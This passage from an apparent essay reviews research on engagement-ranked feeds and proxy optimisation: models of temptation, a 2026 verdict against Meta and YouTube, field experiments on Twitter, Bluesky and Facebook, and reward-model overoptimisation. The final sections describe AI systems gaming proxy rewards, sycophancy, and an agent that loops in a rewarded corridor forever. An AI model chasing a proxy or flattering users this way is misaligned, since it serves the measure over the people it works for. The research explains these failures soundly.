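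So the company needs to know what kind of manifold it is on. One way to find out, suggested by the model, is to ask users after each session how worthwhile it was and check whether longer sessions get better answers. In the worked example, they do at p = 0.5. At p = 0.8 session length makes no difference, and at p = 5/6 longer sessions are worse. The survey would therefore distinguish cases in which the session lengths look alike.

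It could also count the people who have stopped coming. Suppose some users have better things to do, and the time each item takes is worth 1.5 points to them. At p = 0.5 they gain 1 point from a visit, but at p = 0.8 they would lose 3.5, so they stop coming. A company that measured only the average length of visitors' sessions would see it rise from 6 items to 9 and might conclude that the change had succeeded.

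Interface features change the parameters too. Autoplay raises p because it gives system 2 fewer chances to regain control. A reminder to take a break works like a dull item, with little value and no moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues show that mixing kinds of content produces the weighted average of their parameters, so we can calculate the effect of adding reminders. Suppose that one item in ten is a reminder that has no value, never carries the user onward and never satisfies her. If the content is like chips, with p = 0.8, the reminders raise her net utility from 1 to about 1.9. If it is like salad, with p = 0.1, they lower it from 4.9 to 4.3, because she hardly needed the help and now has to sit through the reminders.

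A home screen that offers several programmes makes the user choose, which interrupts system 1, but each thumbnail is also a new chance to tempt it. If every thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, a screen with one will tempt the user 20 per cent of the time and a screen with five will do so 67 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that, under various assumptions, the number of options that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user. They also found a case in which it was lower, because a user who fears getting drawn in becomes choosier about staying.

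### Mistake or motive

A platform can give its users evenings they regret even if it has no interest in profit and wants only to make them happy. Kleinberg and colleagues model such a platform. It cannot observe happiness, so it takes session length as the best available evidence and chooses whatever makes sessions longest. In the worked example it chooses p = 5/6, as would a company that cared only about session length. Regretted evenings can therefore occur without the simpler cause many people would suggest, that companies serve chips on purpose because advertisers pay for attention. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem, because with only her activity to go on, it too would have to favour whatever engaged her.

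*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. The maker sells it like a fridge, so the company profits only if she likes it enough in the long run to buy another or recommend it to friends. The pantry keeps milk in stock and finds new foods that she turns out to enjoy. But she cannot resist Doritos. She used to limit herself by keeping only a few small bags in the house, and the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones. Soon she is eating far more than she wants to, which benefits nobody.

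Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, also reject profit as the only cause, pointing out that the algorithms of non-profit organisations and governments fall short too. But they accept that profit-making firms design algorithms in ways that leave users worse off.

The pantry and the benevolent platform are thought experiments, so they show that a wrong inference is enough to cause harm but not how much of the harm on real platforms comes from it. A mistaken host and a greedy one may refill a guest's bowl equally often. We can tell them apart only when she says she has had enough, because the mistaken host would then stop.

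A Los Angeles jury considered something close to that question in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors found that both companies were negligent in designing their platforms, knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn users adequately. They also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. Because American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, her lawyers had concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Autoplay is a typical example of a feature that raises p in the model.

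If the verdict stands, a mistaken inference cannot be the whole explanation, because a company that knows its product may be hurting people is doing more than misreading their behaviour. But the case concerned one young woman, the jurors were not unanimous, and Meta maintains that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google planned to do the same.

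There is also a theoretical reason to think that commercial pressure makes things worse. *Addictive Platforms* (2022) models companies that can make a service more addictive by lowering its quality. People have less reason to join a more addictive service, but once they have joined, they have more reason to spend the next minute there. When attention is scarce, more competition can lower quality, because each company makes its service more addictive to take attention from the others. A well-meaning company in that market might learn what its users want and still hesitate to act on it.

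The two explanations call for different remedies. Better inference would help the pantry's maker, who wants to know about the Doritos. It would do little for the users of a company that already knows what they want but prefers longer sessions, and it might even help the company find the point just before they quit. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even people who mainly blame profit need a model of users, because regulators have to decide which practices to restrict. They seem right, since a rule against autoplay would protect people from gossip videos but also make a series of lectures slightly more tedious to watch.

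### Whether the deliberate self is the real one

The model treats every item after system 2 loses interest as a loss. Someone who enjoyed the fourth episode at midnight may object that she was not malfunctioning, and that an economist shouldn't favor her wish for an early night over her enjoyment. If each unwanted item gives her half a point of pleasure that deserves to count, her session at p = 0.8 is worth 3 points instead of 1. If the pleasure is worth more than the point she loses in time, longer sessions leave her better off and engagement becomes a good proxy again.

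Economists have long had a principled reason not to second-guess people in this way. Morewedge and colleagues note that economists have been sceptical of any measure except observed behaviour since Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote around 1900. A choice is at least something the person did, while a claim about what she really wanted may be only what the observer thinks is good for her. In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a version of this objection to colleagues who try to correct people's choices for bias. They argued that such corrections assume a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one.

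The best reply is that people themselves often endorse their system 2 preferences. Most smokers want to quit. Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt argued that such a person identifies with one of his desires, so when he acts on the other, he acts against his own will. This gives a designer a reason to favour some preferences over others, and the reason comes from the person, not from an observer. It also limits how far a designer may do so, because a viewer who stays up until midnight and is glad of it has no such conflict.

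But deliberation is not always the better guide. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that quick, automatic responses can be better than considered ones, sometimes substantially, when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. Morewedge and colleagues note that people often cannot explain their preferences, and may know that they like the nachos better without knowing why. A reader who values news about the economy but reads about sport after work may have correctly judged that she is too tired for the economy.

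Kleinberg and Mullainathan also apply their argument to expert judgement, where the charge of paternalism has much less force. Baseball umpires call a strike zone that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rule book, so a system trained on their calls would learn the wrong shape. Anyone can confirm that by reading the rules, but there is no comparable standard for how many Doritos a person should eat. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and concede in a note that nobody can ever hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

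Even a perfect measure of system 2 preferences would not be a measure of considered preferences, because system 2 gives users self-control but not good information or real options. A user might calmly decide to watch an hour of bad medical advice because she believes it, or spend the evening on one platform because all her friends are there. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, point out that people may also want public debate to go well, but cannot express this by clicking or pausing in a feed.

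Some economists have tried to describe temptation without treating one self as the real one. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, distinguish three approaches. In the first, a person's priorities change over time, and she puts immediate benefits ahead of what she planned. In the second, a far-sighted self and a short-sighted self compete, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. The third treats temptation as a property of the options, so it needs only one self, who finds the chips appealing but would still prefer not to have them on the table.

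Anwar and colleagues use the third approach to build a recommender. They score each option on its *enrichment*, or inherent value to the user, and its *temptation*, or immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two scores. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, enrichment counts for 40 per cent and temptation for 60 per cent.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
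|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Baking contest | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Going to sleep | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If her alternative to the video service is her phone, recommending only the documentary is a mistake, because she will pick up the phone and get 1 point of enrichment. The baking contest would have kept her watching and given her 5. Offering both programmes is no better than offering the baking contest alone, because she will choose the contest. If her alternative is sleep, the service should recommend nothing, since even the documentary would keep her up and is worth less to her than sleep. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer alternatives.

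The example shows that a designer who sides with system 2 cannot just recommend what system 2 admires. It does less to settle the argument about paternalism. Anwar and colleagues say that enrichment can represent stated preferences, long-term benefits or other intrinsic values, but these can differ, and somebody has to choose one before the recommender can run. A company that chose long-term benefits would show fewer films late at night than one that asked people what they wanted. It would also need to know whether a particular user would otherwise be asleep or on her phone, which may require more intrusive data than her viewing record.

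What people do to restrain themselves may be the least paternalistic evidence of what they want. The pantry's owner had already chosen a few small bags as a compromise between her two selves. A designer who respected that compromise would need only a rule against undoing arrangements she had made, not a theory about which self was real. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest something similar for platforms. If more users add break reminders to their own feeds as a company increases engagement, the company can infer that the increase is bad for them. It can infer less about users who add none, because they may be content or may not have found the setting.

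## What experiments on social media feeds have measured

To find out whether a feed shows people what they want, researchers need evidence other than clicks, and the most direct way to get it is to ask people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets that the platform had selected for them.

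### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

The researchers recruited the participants in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised feed and covered the page so that they could not react to the tweets. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed already reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so it gives a baseline for judging what the algorithm adds.

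Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, the emotions it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about that side.

The table compares the algorithm's selection with the chronological one. It gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers about the chronological feed varied. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

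| Outcome | Difference made by the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

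Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because a company that wants people to come back has a reason to please them. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The last two rows compare the feeds by *stated preference*. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. According to a 2023 preprint of the same title, people wanted 65 per cent of the algorithm's tweets and 63 per cent of the chronological ones, and did not want 13 per cent of either. They did not want 22 per cent of the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 16 per cent of the political tweets in the chronological feed.

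This result only weakly supports the idea that engagement ranking fills feeds with things people don't want, because users wanted 56 per cent of even the political tweets the algorithm chose. But it does show that the algorithm chose political tweets badly by the users' own standard. Twitter's internal tests would not have revealed this, because they showed that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

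Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether she said she wanted tweets like them. A tweet got 1 point if she did, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not. The feed kept the ten tweets with the most points and broke ties at random. It contained less anger and hostility and more happiness than the engagement-ranked feed.

The feed people asked for had a drawback, however. Almost all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side were removed, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

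The researchers avoided much of this in the simulation by breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets. Hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side. By the preprint's figures, the average person wanted about 13 of the 20 tweets, so people's answers often did not determine which ten to show. A platform may therefore be able to cut hostility considerably without showing people anything they said they didn't want.

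Nobody used the simulated feed, which drew on a pool of only 20 tweets. The algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The baseline also partly reflects the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

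### Quick reactions and replies

People may engage with things they don't want because they react before thinking. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to prejudice. Snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should pick up more prejudice. According to an abstract for Princeton University's *CITP Seminar*, the researchers tested this in a randomised laboratory experiment and found that more automatic behaviour led to more biased algorithms.

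Agan and colleagues then compared two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. People scroll through posts fairly automatically but choose friends more deliberately. News Feed was less likely to show white users their Black friends' posts and, in India, less likely to show Muslims their Hindu friends' posts. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know. According to a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, users described their behaviour as more automatic when they scrolled through posts.

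The Facebook comparison alone can't establish that speed was the cause, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. For example, one ranks posts from existing friends, while the other ranks people the user hasn't befriended. The laboratory experiment does isolate the cause, though in an artificial setting. Together they make a reasonable case that a company should put less trust in records of behaviour that involved less thought.

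Thinking longer may reduce some biases towards people's own group and strengthen others. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook reduced the tilt towards people's own race or religion, while their own simulation suggested that it might increase the tilt towards people's own politics. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. If so, a feed that perfectly served *system 2*, the user's deliberate side, could still be partisan.

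Engagement can mislead for reasons other than speed. Replies take longer than likes, yet *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that replies matched people's values less well than likes did. The researchers recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, to compare each person's stated values with those expressed in posts, which a language model labelled.

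The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from accounts that people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with those people's own values. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. The table lists the parties separately.

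| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Those the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Those in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Those in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Those in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation. When a Democrat replies to argue with a post that offends her, the algorithm learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more of them. Giving replies a lot of weight, as Twitter's formula did in 2023, would make this worse.

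The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The data on people's own engagement covered 24 hours and contained 961 labelled actions by 149 people. Only 6.8 per cent of engagement was replies, which suggests about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation needs a causal test. When they repeated the study, the figure remained negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but became slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04.

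A person's values can also differ from what she wants to read. Someone who cares a great deal about nature may prefer a feed full of jokes. A mismatch between a feed and its users' values is therefore weaker evidence that the feed is failing them than their answers about particular tweets, which Milli and colleagues collected. The difference between liking and replying is more useful to a designer, because it suggests that even reactions that take some effort do not always signal approval.

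### Clickbait on a small forum

A company can argue that it needs revenue and so has to promote whatever people click on. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, written by a member of the team that runs the online forum LessWrong, describes similar trouble when the team tried to recommend good posts. The team used a commercial recommendation service without being able to see how it worked, and compared a randomly chosen group of readers with a control group.

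Early results looked excellent because readers in the test group clicked 20 to 30 per cent more often. But when the team checked what those readers were clicking on, it found that the service kept showing the posts with the most provocative titles, such as one beginning "If you weren't such an idiot". The team member wrote that "the algorithm is good at the stated objective but not my actual objective".

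The team adjusted a setting by hand so that the same few posts would not keep coming back, and also manually set quotas by age. Half of the recommendations had to be more than a year old, 30 per cent had to be between 30 days and a year old, and only 20 per cent could be newer. Clicks fell, but the team accepted this because it preferred the resulting selection.

More feedback would not obviously have solved the problem. The service also recorded whether readers reached the comments section and whether they voted on the post. But votes were rare, people voted on clickbait at least as much as on other posts, and they voted much less on old posts. Although votes are explicit feedback, they favoured much the same posts as clicks did. The team ended up using click rates and inspecting the recommendations itself.

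This account comes from one developer, who rated the quality of the recommended posts at seven out of ten. It includes no survey of readers, who may judge quality differently from the team. Still, the recommender produced clickbait even though LessWrong had little reason to want clicks for their own sake. A company that profits from clicks might have been less willing to give them up.

### Changing the feed for weeks or months

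To learn how people respond to living with a different feed, researchers have to change the feed itself, because a survey of individual posts can't show this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement. The researchers also looked for effects on political opinions, which is a separate question from whether users liked what they saw.

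William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built their own ranking algorithms on Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to do so. *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran for eight weeks around the American presidential election of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

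Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and by nearly 80 per cent after it. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

The researchers removed a good deal of toxic content without making people enjoy the platform less. Brady sees this as evidence against the common assumption that a less toxic feed must be duller. The result may not carry over to bigger platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and less time and money has gone into its feeds. The study's engagement algorithm also didn't measurably raise engagement, so it may be a poor copy of the ones large companies use.

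Other experiments have had mixed results on whether hostile posts increase engagement. According to Milli and colleagues, when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds, those people liked and shared posts as much as before. An earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic content increased engagement. Both findings can be true, since a person may react strongly to an insult but find something else to react to when it is gone.

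Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. If they are right, a company could sometimes keep more users by taking their survey answers into account, but it would have to accept that some of them may spend less time on the platform each day.

### Better for society, slightly worse for the user

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest of these experiments. The researchers used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Each participant kept the platforms' usual ranking or got one of five alternatives, which the researchers had chosen in the hope of improving relations between political opponents.

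Two of the alternatives rearranged existing posts and comments. One moved up those that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the other also moved down insults and outrage. Two more replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and the other with posts that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable. The last added articles from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political views.

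Averaged over the five alternatives, active time changed as follows:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 22 seconds less |
| Reddit | 12 seconds less |
| X | 19 seconds more |

If a platform has already found the ranking that keeps people there longest, any change should reduce the time they spend. The results from Facebook fit that expectation. Those from X don't, although one alternative, the posts meant to appeal to both parties, did reduce time there. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best trade-off between business and society. That seems fair, though the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. X may also have been aiming at something other than time, such as replies.

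The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, as intended. Time on X rose, but the alternatives made people's reported experiences on social media slightly worse on average, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four survey questions. The researchers found no effect on well-being.

Most of the decline in reported experience came from two of the five alternatives. Adding news lowered the index by 0.068 standard deviations, and challenging stereotypes lowered it by 0.064. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike posts that contradict their assumptions, and that material from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced posts they valued. The version that moved compassionate posts up and insults down did not significantly worsen people's experience, and was one of the two that clearly reduced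 hostility between the parties.

All of these effects are small, and many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which makes the comparison between groups more trustworthy.

Their results and the Twitter audit suggest that researchers should not use users' satisfaction with a feed to measure its effect on relations between opponents, or the reverse. The added news made people slightly less hostile to their opponents but also slightly less satisfied. The simulated Twitter feed gave people more of what they say they want but cut them off from their opponents. When the interests of users and society conflict, researchers who call a new algorithm better need to say whether it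 is better for users or for society.

The evidence about what users want is strongest for political posts. The Twitter audit found that engagement ranking selected political tweets that users wanted less, and the Bluesky experiment found that people could have a less toxic feed without enjoying it less. Users in the Twitter audit still slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and neither result shows that people would like every part of their feed better without engagement ranking.

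These experiments also don't measure how much time people would spend on social media if they had perfect self-control. That takes a different design. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment on digital addiction to estimate the share of phone and social media use due to self-control problems.

Survey answers can also differ from considered preferences, since people may answer without good information or real options. A participant who disliked the added news might be glad of it a year later, or might turn it off for good. In the experiments on X and Bluesky, and in the one by Stray and colleagues, the researchers assigned the feeds, so they could not observe which feed people would have chosen after trying them all.

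## What happens when the learned proxy is optimised hard

The people who built these feeds all ranked posts by a proxy, such as predicted engagement or a classifier's rating of how constructive a comment was. They could have optimised those proxies harder by searching through more posts or training their systems for longer. *Goodhart's law* is the usual warning against this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace that wording to 1996 and the ideas behind it to Donald Campbell in 1969 and Charles Goodhart in 1975.

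Goodhart's law is too simple to help a designer much, because optimising a proxy often does help users at first. How long that lasts, and how bad the results then become, depends on what is wrong with the proxy.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Suppose a subscriber's home screen has ten slots. She values both light entertainment and documentaries, but each extra title of one kind adds less than the one before. If *a* slots hold entertainment and *b* hold documentaries, the screen is worth √*a* + √*b* to her, but the service's proxy counts only *a*.

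| Stage | Entertainment (a) | Documentaries (b) | Empty slots | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.24 |
| Empty slots filled | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Four documentaries replaced | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| All documentaries replaced | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every stage. At first the subscriber gains too, because the service is filling unused slots. Once the screen is full, the service can add entertainment only by replacing documentaries, and she ends up slightly worse off than when she started. Most of the loss comes when the last documentary is replaced, so a company that checked at nine slots might have seen little reason to worry.

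Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They describe the world by a number of attributes that a person cares about. True value rises continuously with every attribute, but limited resources stop them all from rising together. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. Pick any level of true value, however low. A system that keeps improving the proxy will eventually push true value down to that level or below it, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold:

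- For every level of true value, the achievable states worth at least that much form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The home screen example shows why the second condition matters. The number of documentaries cannot fall below zero, so true value cannot fall below 3.16. A subscriber who started with one title of each kind, worth 2 points, would gain from complete optimisation, though less than if it had stopped halfway. If the screen were worth ln a + ln b instead, and the service could divide slots into arbitrarily small fractions, her loss would have no limit. With b at 0.001, the value would be about −4.6, and it would keep falling as b approached zero.

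Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the recommender optimises this proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair.

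The theorem assumes that nobody changes the proxy along the way, the assumption real companies are most likely to break. At the start of the example, another entertainment title is worth 0.41 points to the subscriber and another documentary 0.21, so a proxy that counts entertainment is sensible until the two values are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the proxy to include whatever currently matters most, provided the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system might destroy a great deal of something they value for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

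They also consider a system that holds every omitted attribute constant, so it would fill the four empty slots and leave the documentaries alone. This works perfectly in the example, but a designer who could list everything the system must leave unchanged would have much less need for an incomplete proxy.

### When the system selects errors

A proxy can include everything that matters and still mislead because its scores contain errors. Suppose a service scores 1,000 videos, and each score is the video's true value plus an independent error. Both the values and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the video with the highest score gets about 4.6, but its true value is only about 2.3.

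A video can reach the top by being good or by having a lucky error, and the winner has usually had some of both. Gao and colleagues give the formula for independent, normally distributed values and errors that average zero:

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here the variances are equal, so half of any high score is error. Searching harder makes the disappointment larger:

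| Videos searched | Average top score | Average true value of that video |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

However, the subscriber still gets a better video each time. Under these assumptions, more optimisation always increases true value, though by less than it increases the score. A company that took the scores at face value would overestimate the videos' value, but it would have no reason to search less.

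This reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the error grows. For example, suppose every video's error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds z is 1/z². Among 1,000 videos, the largest error will usually be between 20 and 100, while hardly any video has a true value above 3.5. So the top-scoring video is usually the one with the largest error, and its true value averages only about 0.1.

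The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. With normal errors, a score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from a true value and an error of 2.3 each as from a true value of zero and an error of 4.6. With the heavy-tailed errors, a score of 40 could come from a true value of 3 and an error of 37, or from a true value of zero and an error of 40. The smaller error is only about a quarter more likely than the larger one, but a true value of 3 is about 90 times less likely than zero. A score of 40 therefore almost always comes from error alone.

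Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if errors are independent of true values and sufficiently heavier-tailed, choosing only items with ever higher scores eventually gives no more true value than choosing at random. Minutes watched could have errors of this kind, because a series left playing all night adds hours that nobody watched. A company could limit the damage by capping the minutes counted from each session, but a cap can also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a stock-trading system's rewards would remove its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

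### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues studied how true value changes as developers optimise a language model against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models for the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to score the results.

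They used two methods of optimisation. One, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. To measure how far each had moved the model's behaviour, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

The sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the behaviour has not changed. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.2 for the better of two answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

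In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they are lost. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models lost their gains more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance.

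Independent, normally distributed errors would only have slowed the gains, so they cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers in that data were usually better, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Rewarding agreement can lead in the same way to *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

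Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They suspect that Gao's curves fell because the errors were related to true value. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly scores very good and very bad answers but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers worth between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors. Even an unlimited search would return an answer worth no more than about 1, although much better answers exist and the reward model scores them correctly.

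A test on held-back comparisons can miss these problems too. A reward model that greatly overrated one answer in 10,000 and was right about the rest would score almost perfectly. But a system that searched 60,000 answers would find about six overrated ones and choose one of them.

The curves date from the time of GPT-3, and their scores come from a gold model rather than a person. The curves leave out any gap between what people choose when comparing answers and what those people want, so they probably understate the problem. They are better evidence for the shape of overoptimisation than for where it begins in a current chatbot.

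Some training methods use comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length does not fully explain it.

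Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one that follows from the selection problem above. Comparisons can identify the best answer only among those that somebody compared, and the best of M normally distributed values grows very slowly with M. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly:

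gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln M)

Here σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Moving beyond K = ln M brings no further benefit. With 1,000 comparisons that limit is about 6.9, and with a million it is 13.8. Doubling the useful distance therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, and it raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent.

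Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of ln M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gains, while M itself accounted for about half. But ln M without the square root fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest model when the labels were noisy. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on language models trained by reinforcement learning.

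### When the system pursues the means

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to separate *reward*, what a situation is worth in itself, from *value*, which includes what it is likely to lead to. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a chess player who protects her queen only because it helps her win.

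Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding a useful step, which should encourage the system to take it, can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states, which we can call a waiting room, a corridor and a prize room. Suppose a turn in the waiting room is worth nothing, and an attempt to leave succeeds only once in 100 turns. A turn in the corridor loses the system 1 point, but it can stay there indefinitely. The prize is worth 100 points, after which the system returns to the waiting room.

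A full round takes 102 turns on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a turn. Suppose the proxy gives 5 points for each turn in the corridor, because the corridor leads to the prize. Going for the prize then earns about 1.03 proxy points a turn, while standing in the corridor earns 5. The system therefore stays in the corridor forever and loses one real point every turn.

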